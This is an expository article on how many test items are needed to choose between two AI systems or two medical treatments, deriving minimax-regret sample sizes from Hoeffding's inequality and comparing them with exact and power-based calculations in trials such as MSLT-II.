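# How many test items it takes to choose between two AI systems: regret guarantees from Hoeffding's inequality and where they fail

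## The choice between two systems as a statistical decision

An organisation that has to adopt one of two AI systems usually tests both and picks the one that scores higher. The test covers only a sample of the work the system will do, so the worse system can score higher by luck. Statistical decision theory, which judges a method by the consequences of the decisions it leads to, gives a way to measure the average loss from such mistakes and to work out how large a test keeps that loss small. Economists who study the choice between medical treatments or social programmes developed much of the modern theory, and the same mathematics applies to the choice between AI systems.

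Suppose a hospital receives 100,000 patient messages a year and must choose between two AI systems, A and B, to sort them into urgent and routine. It draws 600 messages at random from its inbox, gives 300 to A and the other 300 to B, and has senior nurses determine the right answer for each. A sorts 252 correctly (84%) and B sorts 243 (81%), so the hospital adopts A. Whether 300 messages per system were enough depends on how much the hospital would lose by choosing the worse system.

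### Regret

Each message is an item, and the 300 messages that go to one system form an arm of the test. The outcome of an item is the score the hospital gives the system's handling of it, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target population is all the messages that the adopted system will sort. Each system has a true success rate on that population, and the gap is the difference between the two rates. The hospital observed a difference of 3 points in its sample, but it never observes the gap itself.

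A decision rule specifies which system to choose for each possible test result, and the hospital settles on the rule before seeing any result. The example uses the empirical success rule, under which the hospital adopts whichever system has the higher sample average and tosses a coin if they tie. Other rules include keeping the current system unless its rival wins by a statistically significant margin, and buying the cheaper system without running the test.

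Now suppose that A's true rate is 84% and B's is 80%. With 300 messages per arm, B has about a 10% chance of coming out ahead. If the hospital repeated the test many times on fresh messages, it would adopt A about nine times in ten, and the systems it adopted would average 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 80 = 83.6% correct. Always adopting A would give 84%. The 0.4-point shortfall is the rule's regret, which equals the 4-point gap times the probability of picking the worse system (4 × 0.10 = 0.4). On 100,000 messages a year, that is 400 more errors on average. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, derive the same product for any rule that gives the whole population one option. Under this measure, wrongly adopting B is as bad as wrongly adopting A when the gap is the same size.

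Regret does not simply grow with the gap. For true rates centred on 82% and 300 messages per arm, the usual normal approximation gives these values:

| Gap (points) | Chance of adopting the worse system | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.01 |

The hospital's expected regret is largest when the systems differ by around 2 points. When they are nearly equal, the hospital picks the worse one almost half the time, but the choice makes almost no difference. When they are 10 points apart, picking the worse one would do much more harm, but it hardly ever happens.

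The hospital cannot look up its own row because it does not know the true rates. A state of the world specifies everything the hospital does not know, which here is the pair of true success rates. A rule's maximum regret is its largest regret over all the states the hospital thinks possible. If any pair of rates from 0 to 100% is possible, the empirical success rule with 300 messages per arm has a maximum regret of about 0.7 points. It reaches this maximum when the two rates are near 50%, where scores are noisiest, and 3 points apart. A hospital that is confident both systems get at least 75% right can rule out all other states, which lowers the maximum to about 0.6 points. Tetenov (2017) points out in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments* that ruling out states can lower the sample size a guarantee requires but can never raise it.

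No rule that works from a finite sample can be expected to have zero regret in every state, so Manski and Tetenov look for a rule that is epsilon-optimal, meaning that its maximum regret is no larger than epsilon, a number the decision maker chooses. The hospital's test was large enough for an epsilon of 1 point, so whatever the true rates are, the procedure's average result falls at most 1 point short of the better system. The test was too small for an epsilon of half a point. Manski and Tetenov suggest setting epsilon at the smallest difference that matters in practice, which medical researchers call the minimum clinically meaningful difference. When the gap between the systems is no larger than epsilon, even a coin toss has regret within epsilon, so only wider gaps can break the guarantee. Tetenov repeats the suggestion but also records a suspicion that trial planners often pick this difference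 afterwards to justify a sample size they had chosen for other reasons, and a software buyer could do the same with epsilon.

The guarantee also applies to the procedure before any data arrive, as Opocher (2026) stresses in *Producing Policy Recommendations*. A hospital that has seen A score 84% and B score 81% cannot work out from a maximum regret of 0.7 points how likely A is to be the better system. Opocher still gives regret a concrete interpretation. If the decision maker had to pay back the value lost on every case affected by the wrong choice, worst-case regret would be the largest bill. Strictly, it is the largest average bill over repeated tests. A hospital that chose the worse of two systems 4 points apart would owe for all 4 points, or 4,000 messages a year.

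### Origins

The statistician Abraham Wald set out the framework between 1945 and 1950. He treated the use of data as the choice of a statistical decision function, a rule that maps every possible sample to an action, and judged each rule by its average performance over repeated samples. The decision maker lists the possible states of the world, discards any rule that another rule matches in every state and beats in at least one, and chooses among the remaining rules by some criterion. Wald considered the minimax criterion, which favours the rule with the best worst case. This criterion is useless for the hospital because in the worst state both systems get every message wrong, so all rules do equally badly, including one that ignores the test. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, give this as the reason researchers often turn to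 minimax regret, which favours the rule with the smallest maximum regret. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, credits this criterion to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951. Under it, a state in which no choice could have helped carries no weight, and the states that matter are those where the choice makes a large difference. A Bayesian would instead put a probability on every state and minimise the average loss. Manski and Tetenov find that approach compelling for anyone with credible probabilities, but doubt that most decision makers have them.

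Charles Manski applied minimax regret to the choice of treatments after a randomised experiment in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), and used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the regret of empirical success rules. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, replaced the bound with exact values. For outcomes of 0 or 1 and arms of equal size, Stoye proved that the empirical success rule with ties split evenly is the minimax-regret rule, meaning that no other rule has a smaller maximum regret. Proofs of this type use an imaginary game in which the decision maker picks a rule and an opponent, called Nature, picks the true rates to make regret large. As the table above shows, a wider gap between the rates makes each mistake more harmful but also rarer, so Nature has to balance the two. If neither player can gain by changing strategy,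 the decision maker's rule is a minimax-regret rule.

When a coin toss decides which system gets each message, the empirical success rule and the minimax-regret rule always agree if the arms turn out equal, but they can disagree if the arms are unequal. Suppose the hospital has 20 messages. A receives 8 and sorts 7 correctly (88%), and B receives 12 and sorts 10 correctly (83%). Under the empirical success rule, the hospital would choose A. The minimax-regret rule for this design, which Stoye restates in the 2007 paper, adds A's successes to B's failures and subtracts A's failures and B's successes. That gives 7 + 2 − 1 − 10 = −2. Because the result is negative, the hospital should adopt B.

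### Hoeffding's inequality

Exact regret is hard to compute outside special cases like Stoye's. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, covers every kind of bounded outcome, and the price is some looseness. Take n independent observations, each between 0 and 1, and write X̄ for their average and μ for the expected value of that average. For any positive t,

P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

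The same bound applies to the probability that the average falls below μ by t or more, and doubling it bounds the probability of a deviation that large in either direction. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the version for sums, in which each observation may have its own lower and upper limits. Dividing the sum by n turns this into the formula above.

With n = 300 and t = 0.08, the right-hand side is exp(−3.84), or about 0.021, so A's score exceeds its true rate by 8 points or more in at most about 2.1% of tests. If A's true rate is 84%, the actual chance is below one in 10,000. The bound is this loose because it depends only on n, t and the range, so it has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1.

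Hoeffding's inequality also holds at every sample size, unlike the ordinary margin of error. That margin rests on the central limit theorem, under which averages approach a normal curve as n grows, but the theorem does not bound how far they are from it at 30 items or at 300. Hoeffding's proof takes no limit, and each step holds for any n. It uses the exponential of c times the total deviation of the n observations from their expected values, where c is a positive number. This exponential is never negative, so it can only rarely be many times its own average, and a ceiling on that average gives a ceiling on the chance of a large deviation. Because the observations are independent, the average is a product with one factor per observation. Because each observation stays between 0 and 1, no factor can exceed exp(c²/8), whatever the distribution inside that range. The probability that the mean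 of the observations exceeds its expected value by at least t is therefore at most exp(nc²/8 − cnt), which is smallest at c = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

When choosing between two systems, the error that matters is the error in the difference between their average scores. Manski and Tetenov bound the chance that this difference has the wrong sign, then multiply that bound by the true gap between the systems to bound the expected regret. This gives a number of items per system that is sufficient to keep expected regret within a given epsilon.

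The argument requires bounded outcomes, independent observations and a sample size n fixed in advance. Without bounds on the outcomes, the factors have no upper limit. A right-or-wrong score qualifies, as does a mark from 1 to 10 once rescaled, but the harm from overlooking a heart attack does not unless the hospital sets an upper limit on it. Without independence, the average does not split into a product. If the 300 messages came from 30 patients who wrote ten each, a system that had trouble with one patient's spelling could get all ten of that patient's messages wrong, and the 300 messages would carry less information than 300 independent ones. If the tester checks the score after every message and stops as soon as A is ahead, n depends on the data and the score at that moment is biased in A's favor.

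### What the decision needs besides

Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a sample average is to fall far from its own expected value, which may not be the value that matters for the decision. If all 600 messages had come from the dermatology clinic, both scores would probably be close to the true rates for dermatology, but the hospital would know little about how the systems handle chest pain. A guarantee about regret requires items drawn at random from the target population. Statisticians call separate random draws from one fixed population independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Opocher notes that the standard theory implicitly assumes that the sampled population matches the one where the decision will apply. The match is rarely exact. Manski and Tetenov note that the subjects of clinical trials are generally people who met certain criteria and agreed to take part. Similarly,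 a hospital that tests on last year's messages assumes that next year's will resemble them.

The decision also needs outcomes measured without error. If the nurses' answer key is sometimes wrong, the scores measure agreement with the nurses rather than correctness. Random grading errors that affect both systems equally shrink the measured gap. For example, if the key misgrades one answer in ten, a true gap of 4 points becomes 3.2. Errors that favour one system are worse because they can reverse the ranking, and a larger sample then makes the wrong choice more likely.

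Real tests of AI systems strain all five assumptions. Outcomes in AdvBench, a fixed list of harmful requests, are still bounded, but the harms that matter may be so rare that any useful epsilon is a tiny fraction of the range. Independence is doubtful when two models answer the same questions, as on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and when many questions come from one template, as in GSM-Symbolic, or one code repository, as in SWE-bench. A sample size fixed in advance is a poor fit for red teams, testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour and plan each attempt around what the last one achieved. SWE-bench Verified, a hand-screened set of past problems from public software projects, is not a random sample from the target population for any buyer whose own code looks different. In MT-Bench, a single AI judge marks every answer, so the assumption of measurement without error is doubtful.

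## A two-arm clinical trial: from Hoeffding's inequality to a sample size

A randomised clinical trial comes closer to meeting those five assumptions than any of the AI tests. The investigators fix the number of patients in advance and assign treatments at random, and one patient's recovery usually has no effect on another's. Manski and Tetenov calculated their sample sizes for this setting. The journal version, *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice* (2016), gives exact figures for two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes and a simpler bound that covers many more cases.

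Suppose a health service must pick one of two antibiotics for all its patients with a certain infection. A trial gives each drug to n patients. Each patient's outcome is a number between 0 and 1, which can be either a graded recovery score or simply 1 for cured and 0 for not cured. The service follows the empirical success rule and adopts the drug with the higher average outcome.

### From a deviation bound to a regret bound

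Suppose drug a is truly better than drug b, by a gap of D. The service makes a mistake when b's average in the trial is higher than a's. If the averages tie, the service tosses a coin, but the derivation counts every tie as a mistake because this can only raise the bound.

Over repeated trials, b's average minus a's has an expected value of −D. For b to draw level or lead, the difference has to land at least D above that value, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens. The difference is a sum of 2n independent terms, one per patient. Each patient on b adds their outcome divided by n, and each patient on a subtracts theirs divided by n, so every term moves within a range 1/n wide. In the version of the inequality for sums, the chance of landing t or more above the expected value is at most exp(−2t²/S), where S is the total of the squared widths. Here S = 2n × 1/n² = 2/n and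 t = D, which gives

P(adopting the worse drug) ≤ exp(−nD²).

For a single average of n outcomes the exponent would be −2nD². It is half as large here because both averages are noisy. Regret is the gap times the chance of a mistake, so

regret ≤ D·exp(−nD²).

The service does not know D, so it needs the value of D that makes the right-hand side largest. The derivative with respect to D is exp(−nD²)(1 − 2nD²), which is positive up to D = 1/√(2n) and negative after that. At the peak the exponent is exactly −1/2, and therefore

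maximum regret ≤ 1/√(2en) ≈ 0.43/√n.

Requiring this to be no larger than epsilon and solving for n gives the sample size per arm:

n ≥ 1/(2e·epsilon²) ≈ 0.184/epsilon².

For an epsilon of 0.05, or 5 percentage points on the cure rate, the formula gives 73.6, so 74 patients per arm are enough. Halving epsilon quadruples the number of patients needed. The formula doesn't depend on the difference between the drugs' cure rates, so the service can choose a sample size without guessing it.

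As in the hospital's table, regret is small when the gap is very small or very large. With 74 patients per arm, the regret bound is just under 1 point at a gap of 1 point and below 0.04 points at a gap of 30. The regret bound is largest, at just under 5 points, when the gap is 8.2 points, and this is the gap that determines the sample size. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a mistake there at 61%, although a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. Most of the waste in the formula comes from this loose bound.

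All these probabilities are taken over the samples that the trial could have drawn. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, contrasts this with the computer science practice of fitting a prediction method to one data set and scoring it on another, and argues that we can learn nothing beyond that test from a score on one test sample. This is too strong when the test sample was drawn at random from a known population, because Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability that the score is far from its population mean. Manski allows in a footnote that standard statistical theory can handle some such cases. His objection is much stronger for test sets with no known sampling process.

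### Wider ranges and unequal arms

The derivation changes little if outcomes lie in some other bounded range. If the highest and lowest possible outcomes are M apart, every width in the sum grows by a factor of M, and the condition becomes

n ≥ (1/2e)·(M/epsilon)².

Suppose the outcome is days in hospital, from 0 to 30, and the service is willing to lose one day on average. The trial needs 166 patients per arm. If stays can last up to 60 days, it needs 663 per arm, even if hardly anyone stays that long. The formula depends on the possible range of stays rather than their typical spread, so a carelessly chosen upper limit can add many patients to the trial.

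With n_a patients on one drug and n_b on the other, S becomes M²(1/n_a + 1/n_b), and the same maximisation gives

maximum regret ≤ ½·e^(−1/2)·M·√(1/n_a + 1/n_b).

With 148 patients and outcomes between 0 and 1, an even split gives a bound of 0.050, while 37 on one drug and 111 on the other gives 0.058. Manski and Tetenov prove that equal arms minimise the bound for any fixed total. Unequal arms make sense only when data on one drug are already available. If the service already knew the old drug's cure rate exactly, from a very large set of perfectly comparable records, S would include only the new drug's term, and 37 patients on the new drug, instead of 74 on each drug, would keep the bound at 0.05.

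### The exact sample sizes

When each patient is either cured or not, regret can be computed exactly, without Hoeffding's inequality. The number of cures in each arm follows a binomial distribution, so a computer can add up the probabilities of every result in which the worse drug leads, add half the probability of a tie, and multiply the total by the gap between the cure rates. Manski and Tetenov did this for all pairs of cure rates between 0 and 1, raising n one patient at a time until the largest regret fell to epsilon.

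| Epsilon | Exact minimum per arm | Normal approximation, before rounding up | Hoeffding bound, per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 144.5 | 1,840 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 16.05 | 205 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 5.8 | 74 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 1.4 | 19 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.6 | 9 |

The bottom row can be checked by hand. With one patient per arm, the service adopts the drug whose patient recovered and tosses a coin if both or neither did. The chance of adopting the worse drug is then (1 − D)/2 for any two cure rates that differ by D. Regret is therefore D(1 − D)/2, which peaks at 0.125 when the gap is 50 points. That is within 0.15 but not within 0.10. With no trial, tossing a coin between the drugs has a maximum regret of 0.5, so the first two patients reduce the maximum regret by three quarters.

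The middle column comes from treating the difference between the two averages as normally distributed. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, use this approximation, under which the chance of a mistake is Φ(−z). Here z is the gap divided by the standard error of the difference, and Φ(−z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −z. Regret is then the standard error times z·Φ(−z), and the largest value that z·Φ(−z) can take is about 0.17, at z = 0.75. Ishihara and Kitagawa (2021), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, arrive at the same constant as a special case of a method for combining several studies. So

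maximum regret ≈ 0.17 × the standard error of the difference.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard error is largest when both cure rates are near one half, where it equals 1/√(2n). Substituting this value into the approximation gives n ≥ 0.0144/epsilon², and rounding up reproduces all five exact figures, even those for one and two patients. If the service already knows that both drugs cure about 90% of patients, it can use a smaller standard error, and about 52 patients per arm are enough for an epsilon of 0.01. For the same epsilon, 145 per arm would be enough whatever the cure rates.

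In the 145-patient trial the largest standard error is 0.059, so the worst gap is about 4.4 points, and at that gap the service picks the worse drug about 23% of the time. For the same trial, Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, puts the worst gap at about 3 points and the chance of a mistake at about 35%. Both pairs of figures multiply to a regret of about 1 point. But at a gap of 3 points the chance of a mistake is closer to 30%, so Manski's figures are probably rough readings from a regret curve that is nearly flat at the top.

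### Why the bound is ten times too large

Hoeffding's inequality covers every distribution between 0 and 1, and Manski and Tetenov mention that their bound does not use the information that outcomes are binary. Using that information would tighten the bound only slightly, except in very small trials. A fair coin has the largest variance of any distribution between 0 and 1, so yes-or-no outcomes near 50% are already the noisiest case.

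Measuring the gap in standard errors again shows where most of the loss arises. Let z be the gap D divided by the standard error, 1/√(2n). Then nD² equals z²/2, so Hoeffding's bound on the chance of a mistake is exp(−z²/2), while the normal curve gives Φ(−z). Both shrink at about the same exponential rate, so for large gaps the inequality overstates an already tiny probability by a fairly modest factor. But the gap that produces the most regret is less than one standard error, where mistakes are still common and the overstatement matters much more. At z = 0.75, the inequality gives 75% and the normal curve 23%. When each curve is multiplied by the gap and maximised, the Hoeffding bound on regret is about 3.6 times the real maximum. Because regret falls only with the square root of n, guaranteeing the same regret through Hoeffding's bound takes about 12.7 times as many patients.

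Better inequalities recover part of this. In *On Hoeffding's Inequalities*, Bentkus (2004) points out that Hoeffding's bounds cannot be improved as long as they are a product with one factor per observation. Bentkus drops that form by replacing the exponential function in the proof with one that is zero below a threshold and rises as a power above it. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the chance that their sum reaches a whole number x is then at most e (about 2.72) times the chance of getting at least x heads in n flips of a biased coin, whose probability of heads is the average of the expected outcomes.

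Manski and Tetenov calculate that this would cut their regret bound by up to 23.5% in large trials. A cut of that size would reduce the required sample by about 41%, from 1,840 patients per arm to about 1,080. The exact figure is 145. The factor e accounts for almost all of the remaining gap, since a regret bound e times too high makes the trial about e² = 7.4 times too large. Bentkus suspects that the constants can be improved, but calls finding the best ones for independent observations a very difficult problem. Manski and Tetenov conclude that computing exact sizes is worthwhile wherever it is feasible.

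### Graded outcomes and Schlag's eleven tests

The exact figures hold only for yes-or-no outcomes. With graded scores, the empirical success rule can do worse in very small trials. Suppose drug a gives a full recovery, scored 1, to one patient in seven and does nothing for the rest, while drug b always gives a score barely above 0. With six patients per arm, there is a 40% chance that all six patients on drug a score 0 and the service adopts drug b. The regret is about 0.057, above the guaranteed maximum of 0.05 for yes-or-no outcomes with six patients per arm. With one patient per arm, a similar example gives a regret of nearly 0.25, compared with 0.125 for yes-or-no outcomes. Stoye likewise warns that empirical success rules can fall well short of the minimax-regret rule when samples are small.

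The service can fix this by randomly turning each graded score into a success or a failure, so that a score of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The drugs' true averages stay the same and every outcome is now 0 or 1, so the exact figures apply again. The added randomness discards information and makes some decisions worse, but it rules out the lopsided cases that cause the problem.

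Schlag (2006), in *ELEVEN*, proves a result of this kind for any outcomes between 0 and 1. Under what Schlag calls the binomial average rule, 11 tests are enough to limit maximum regret to 5%, and no rule can do it with fewer. The 11 tests are the total for both treatments, one fewer than the 12 patients in the table. The twelfth patient adds nothing in the worst case, where the two cure rates lie equally far above and below 50%. A cure on a is then exactly as likely as a failure on b, so each counts as one vote for a. After 11 votes one drug must be ahead. A twelfth vote matters only if the lead is a single vote, when it can produce a tie and a coin toss, which is exactly as likely to correct a mistake as to create one.

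### What a small maximum regret tolerates

Most doctors would find a trial with 11 or 12 patients absurd. So few patients are enough partly because 5 points of average regret is a fairly generous allowance. The average can also hide a lot of variation. In the trial with one patient per arm, the worst case is a gap of 50 points. The service then loses nothing in three trials out of four and 50 points in the fourth. Its average regret is 12.5 points, the same as if it were certain to lose 12.5 points.

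*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) criticises the usual focus on average regret for ignoring this uncertainty. It proposes averaging a nonlinear function of the loss instead, such as its square, which gives large losses extra weight. For the one-patient trial at a 50-point gap, the square root of the average squared loss is 25 points, twice the ordinary regret. The criterion also affects which rules look good. Under average regret, the best rule gives every patient the same treatment after the trial, however close the result was.

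Controlling the average loss is sensible for a buyer who makes many separate choices of similar size, because good and bad luck will tend to even out. It is less suitable for a health service that will choose one antibiotic and use it for ten years. The service can still use the method with a smaller epsilon, which reduces both the average loss and the chance of a large one, although epsilon does not directly specify that chance.

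### When the trial uses up the patients

Manski and Tetenov assume that the trial's patients are a negligible part of the population, and they leave finite populations to further work. The assumption fails for a rare disease. Half the patients in the trial get the worse drug, and each patient who takes part leaves one fewer to benefit from the result.

Kawato and Sakaguchi include both effects. If m of the N patients take part in the trial, the m/2 who get the worse drug add the gap times m/2 to total regret, and the patients outside the trial add the gap times (N − m) times the chance of a mistake. Under the normal approximation, they prove that a trial with N/3 patients has lower total regret than any larger trial, for every nonzero gap and every amount of noise.

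The figure of one third comes from the case most favourable to big trials, where the gap between the drugs is tiny compared with the noise. The chance of a mistake then starts at one half and falls by an amount roughly proportional to √m, so the total benefit of the trial is proportional to √m·(N − m), which is largest at m = N/3. A clearer difference between the drugs shows up sooner, so the best trial is smaller.

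If only 300 people have the disease, the limit is 100 trial patients. The Hoeffding bound for an epsilon of 0.05 would require 148 patients, while the exact calculation requires 12. A loose bound here wastes money and also exposes extra patients to the worse drug. A hospital that compares two AI systems on stored messages avoids this harm, since nobody acts on the answers.

### Separate choices for separate groups

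The service might also prescribe one antibiotic to adults and the other to children. If it wants regret within epsilon in each group, it runs the calculation twice. For an epsilon of 0.05, the Hoeffding bound then requires 74 adults and 74 children per arm. If it only wants the average regret over all patients to stay within epsilon, it can recruit fewer patients from the smaller group, where mistakes affect fewer people. Manski and Tetenov show that the best sample sizes are then roughly proportional to each group's share of the population raised to the power 2/3. With 80% adults and 20% children, about 92 adults and 37 children per arm are enough, which reduces the total per arm from 148 to 129.

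The looseness of the bounds also adds up across groups. Schlag reports that two groups need 22 tests in total for a maximum error of 5%, whereas earlier results required more than 200.

### More than two treatments

With more than two treatments, there are more ways to choose the wrong one, and exact calculation becomes hard. Manski and Tetenov give two bounds for K treatments with n patients each and outcomes between 0 and 1.

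One applies the two-drug argument to every inferior treatment in turn and adds up the results. There are K − 1 of them, so

maximum regret ≤ (K − 1)/√(2en).

Adding up is wasteful when K is large, because the service can adopt only one treatment and so can make only one mistake. The other bound avoids the sum. If the service adopts an inferior treatment, its loss can be no larger than the amount by which the trial overstated that treatment's advantage over the best one. The expected value of the largest such overstatement therefore bounds the regret, and the exponential technique behind Hoeffding's inequality gives

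maximum regret ≤ √(ln K / n).

The adding-up bound is better for two or three treatments, and the logarithmic bound is better for four or more. With seven treatments, the constant in front of 1/√n is 2.57 for the adding-up bound and 1.40 for the logarithmic one, or 1.35 for a version of the logarithmic bound that needs a little numerical work. These bounds all apply to the empirical success rule. No exact minimax-regret rule is known in general, but *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* extends an earlier proof to show that the empirical success rule is asymptotically optimal in this setting.

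Manski and Tetenov apply the bounds to a trial of treatments for high blood pressure that Materson and colleagues published in 1993. The trial had seven arms (six drugs and a placebo), and its outcome was the share of patients whose blood pressure reached a target. The investigators had set 15 percentage points as the smallest clinically important difference. With epsilon set to 0.15, the sharpest bound gives 1.3481²/0.15² = 80.8, so 81 patients per arm are enough. The adding-up bound requires 295.

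The trial enrolled between 178 and 188 patients per arm, more than twice the sufficient number. At 178 per arm, the same bound guarantees a maximum regret of no more than about 10 points, and the true maximum is probably well below that because these bounds are loose for two arms. Materson and colleagues reported their results as hypothesis tests and were not aiming for a regret guarantee. Manski and Tetenov acknowledge that nobody can know what epsilon Materson's team would have chosen.

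## The melanoma trial MSLT-II: a regret guarantee compared with statistical power

Most medical researchers choose a trial's size by calculating its statistical power, which can give a very different answer from a regret calculation. The second Multicenter Selective Lymphadenectomy Trial (MSLT-II) compared two options for patients whose melanoma, a skin cancer, had spread to a nearby lymph node. The investigators assigned 971 patients to dissection, in which surgeons remove the remaining lymph nodes in the region, and 968 to observation, in which doctors monitor the nodes by ultrasound. Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, conclude that 244 patients per arm would have been enough to choose between the two.

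### The power calculation

A power calculation starts from a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis in MSLT-II was that the two options give the same three-year survival rate, counting only deaths from melanoma. Researchers reject the null hypothesis if the observed difference is larger than chance would easily produce. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. By convention, researchers set the chance of a Type I error at 5%, then recruit enough patients to keep the chance of a Type II error at 10 to 20% for some difference they consider important. Power is the chance of detecting that difference, or one minus the chance of a Type II error.

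The MSLT-II investigators chose a difference of 5 percentage points. They estimated that 1,925 patients would give them 83% power to detect it, so they accepted a 17% chance of missing a difference of that size.

### The welfare function and the 244 patients

Dissection can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling, so the option with better survival is not necessarily better for patients. Manski and Tetenov give each patient a score of 1 for surviving three years and 0 for dying, and subtract 0.2 if a patient develops lymphedema after dissection. They took the 0.2 from a study that asked cancer patients how much lymphedema reduces their quality of life. Under this welfare function, dissection is better only if it raises the survival rate by more than 0.2 times the lymphedema rate. If a quarter of patients develop lymphedema, dissection has to save more than 5 extra patients in 100.

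Manski and Tetenov set epsilon by multiplying two of the investigators' numbers, a 17% chance of losing 5 percentage points, which gives a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points. They then searched by computer for the largest regret under the empirical success rule, allowing any rates of survival and lymphedema. This maximum was above 0.0085 with 243 patients per arm and below it with 244.

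The normal approximation from the antibiotic example gives the same answer by hand. It puts maximum regret at 0.17 times the standard error of the difference, so the standard error can be at most 0.05. Scores under observation are 0 or 1, so their variance is at most 0.25. Scores under dissection run from −0.2 to 1, so their variance is at most 1.2²/4 = 0.36. With n patients per arm, the standard error is therefore at most √(0.61/n), which equals 0.05 when n is 244. If lymphedema did not matter, the variances would sum to at most 0.50, and 200 patients per arm would be enough.

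The variance reaches 0.36 only if half the dissected patients survive without lymphedema and the other half die with it, which would be strange. If 86% of patients in both arms survive, and 24% of dissected patients get lymphedema whether they survive or die, about 100 patients per arm would be enough. But the Hoeffding bound for this welfare function requires 3,106 per arm, more than MSLT-II enrolled. Manski and Tetenov's claim that the trial was too large therefore depends on calculating regret more exactly than Hoeffding's inequality allows.

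The trial found 86% survival in both arms, according to the review *Clinical Significance of Distant Metastasis-Free Survival (DMFS) in Melanoma*. Almost a quarter of patients developed lymphedema after dissection, compared with 6.3% under observation. If lymphedema counts equally in both arms, observation leads by about 3.5 points of welfare. *The Evolution of the Sentinel Node Biopsy in Melanoma*, another review, reports that the cancer returned in the regional lymph nodes of 23% of patients under observation and 8% after dissection. The welfare function ignores these recurrences. If each one lowered a patient's score by more than about 0.24, dissection would lead. Recruiting more patients can't fix a score that leaves out something they care about. An AI buyer who scores only accuracy has the same problem if one system is much slower.

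### Why power does not determine regret

Power gives the chance of an error at one chosen gap, but the largest regret can occur at a different gap. Manski and Tetenov describe a design with a 5% chance of a Type I error and a 20% chance of missing a 10-point difference, which needs 309 patients per arm. In this example, doctors keep the established treatment unless the new one is significantly better. If the new treatment is better by 10 points, regret is 0.20 × 10 = 2 points. The maximum regret is 3.4 points, which occurs when the new treatment is better by about 6 points and doctors miss the improvement about 57% of the time.

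With the same 309 patients per arm, doctors who simply adopted the treatment with the higher average would have a maximum regret of only 0.7 points. Under the normal approximation, maximum regret is 0.84 times the standard error for the 5% test and 0.17 times for the empirical success rule. That is a factor of about five, so choosing by the test takes about 24 times as many patients to reach the same guarantee. Manski and Tetenov's exact calculations for yes-or-no outcomes show the same pattern:

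| Epsilon | Patients per arm, empirical success rule | Patients per arm, 5% test | Patients per arm, 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 879 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 79 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

The same distinction affects the epsilon of 0.85 points that Manski and Tetenov chose for MSLT-II. This is the regret at a gap of exactly 5 points, and the investigators never said it was the most they would accept at other gaps. If doctors had used the trial's 5% test on survival to decide whether to change treatment, the maximum regret would have been about 1.7 points for survival rates near 85%, and 2.3 points for rates near 50%. The 244-patient design therefore meets a stricter standard than the actual trial did under that rule.

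### Average loss and the chance of a bad choice

A bound on maximum regret limits only the average loss, so a single trial can still have a fair chance of picking the worse option. Suppose the true rates of survival and lymphedema were those found in MSLT-II, which make observation better than dissection by 3.5 points. A trial with 244 patients per arm would favour dissection about 13% of the time, giving an average loss of about 0.5 points, which is within the guarantee. With 970 patients per arm, it would favour dissection about 1% of the time.

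A decision maker who wants a high chance of a good choice can set a second number, delta, as the largest acceptable chance of losing more than epsilon. If the gap between the options is no larger than epsilon, even the wrong choice cannot lose more than epsilon. If the gap D is larger, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong choice to exp(−nD²), which is smaller than exp(−n·epsilon²). It is therefore enough to make exp(−n·epsilon²) no larger than delta, which gives

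n ≥ ln(1/delta)/epsilon² per arm.

With epsilon and delta both at 0.05, the formula for the high-probability guarantee gives 1,199 patients per arm, compared with 74 for the guarantee on average regret. For any epsilon, the ratio is 2e·ln(1/delta), which is about 16 when delta is 0.05 and 25 when it is 0.01. Sharper calculations reduce both sample sizes but widen the ratio. For yes-or-no outcomes, the normal approximation gives about 540 patients per arm for the high-probability guarantee, while 6 are enough for the guarantee on average regret.

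Both formulas apply before the test. Afterwards, a buyer may want to know how bad the chosen option could be. Opocher describes a method by Andrews and Chen that gives each recommendation an upper limit on its regret, calculated to hold in, say, 95% of samples. In the hospital example, system A led by 3 points with 300 messages per arm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed difference overstates A's advantage by 10 points or more in at most 5% of tests, so the hospital can report that A is at most 7 points worse than B. With the normal approximation, the limit is about 2 points.

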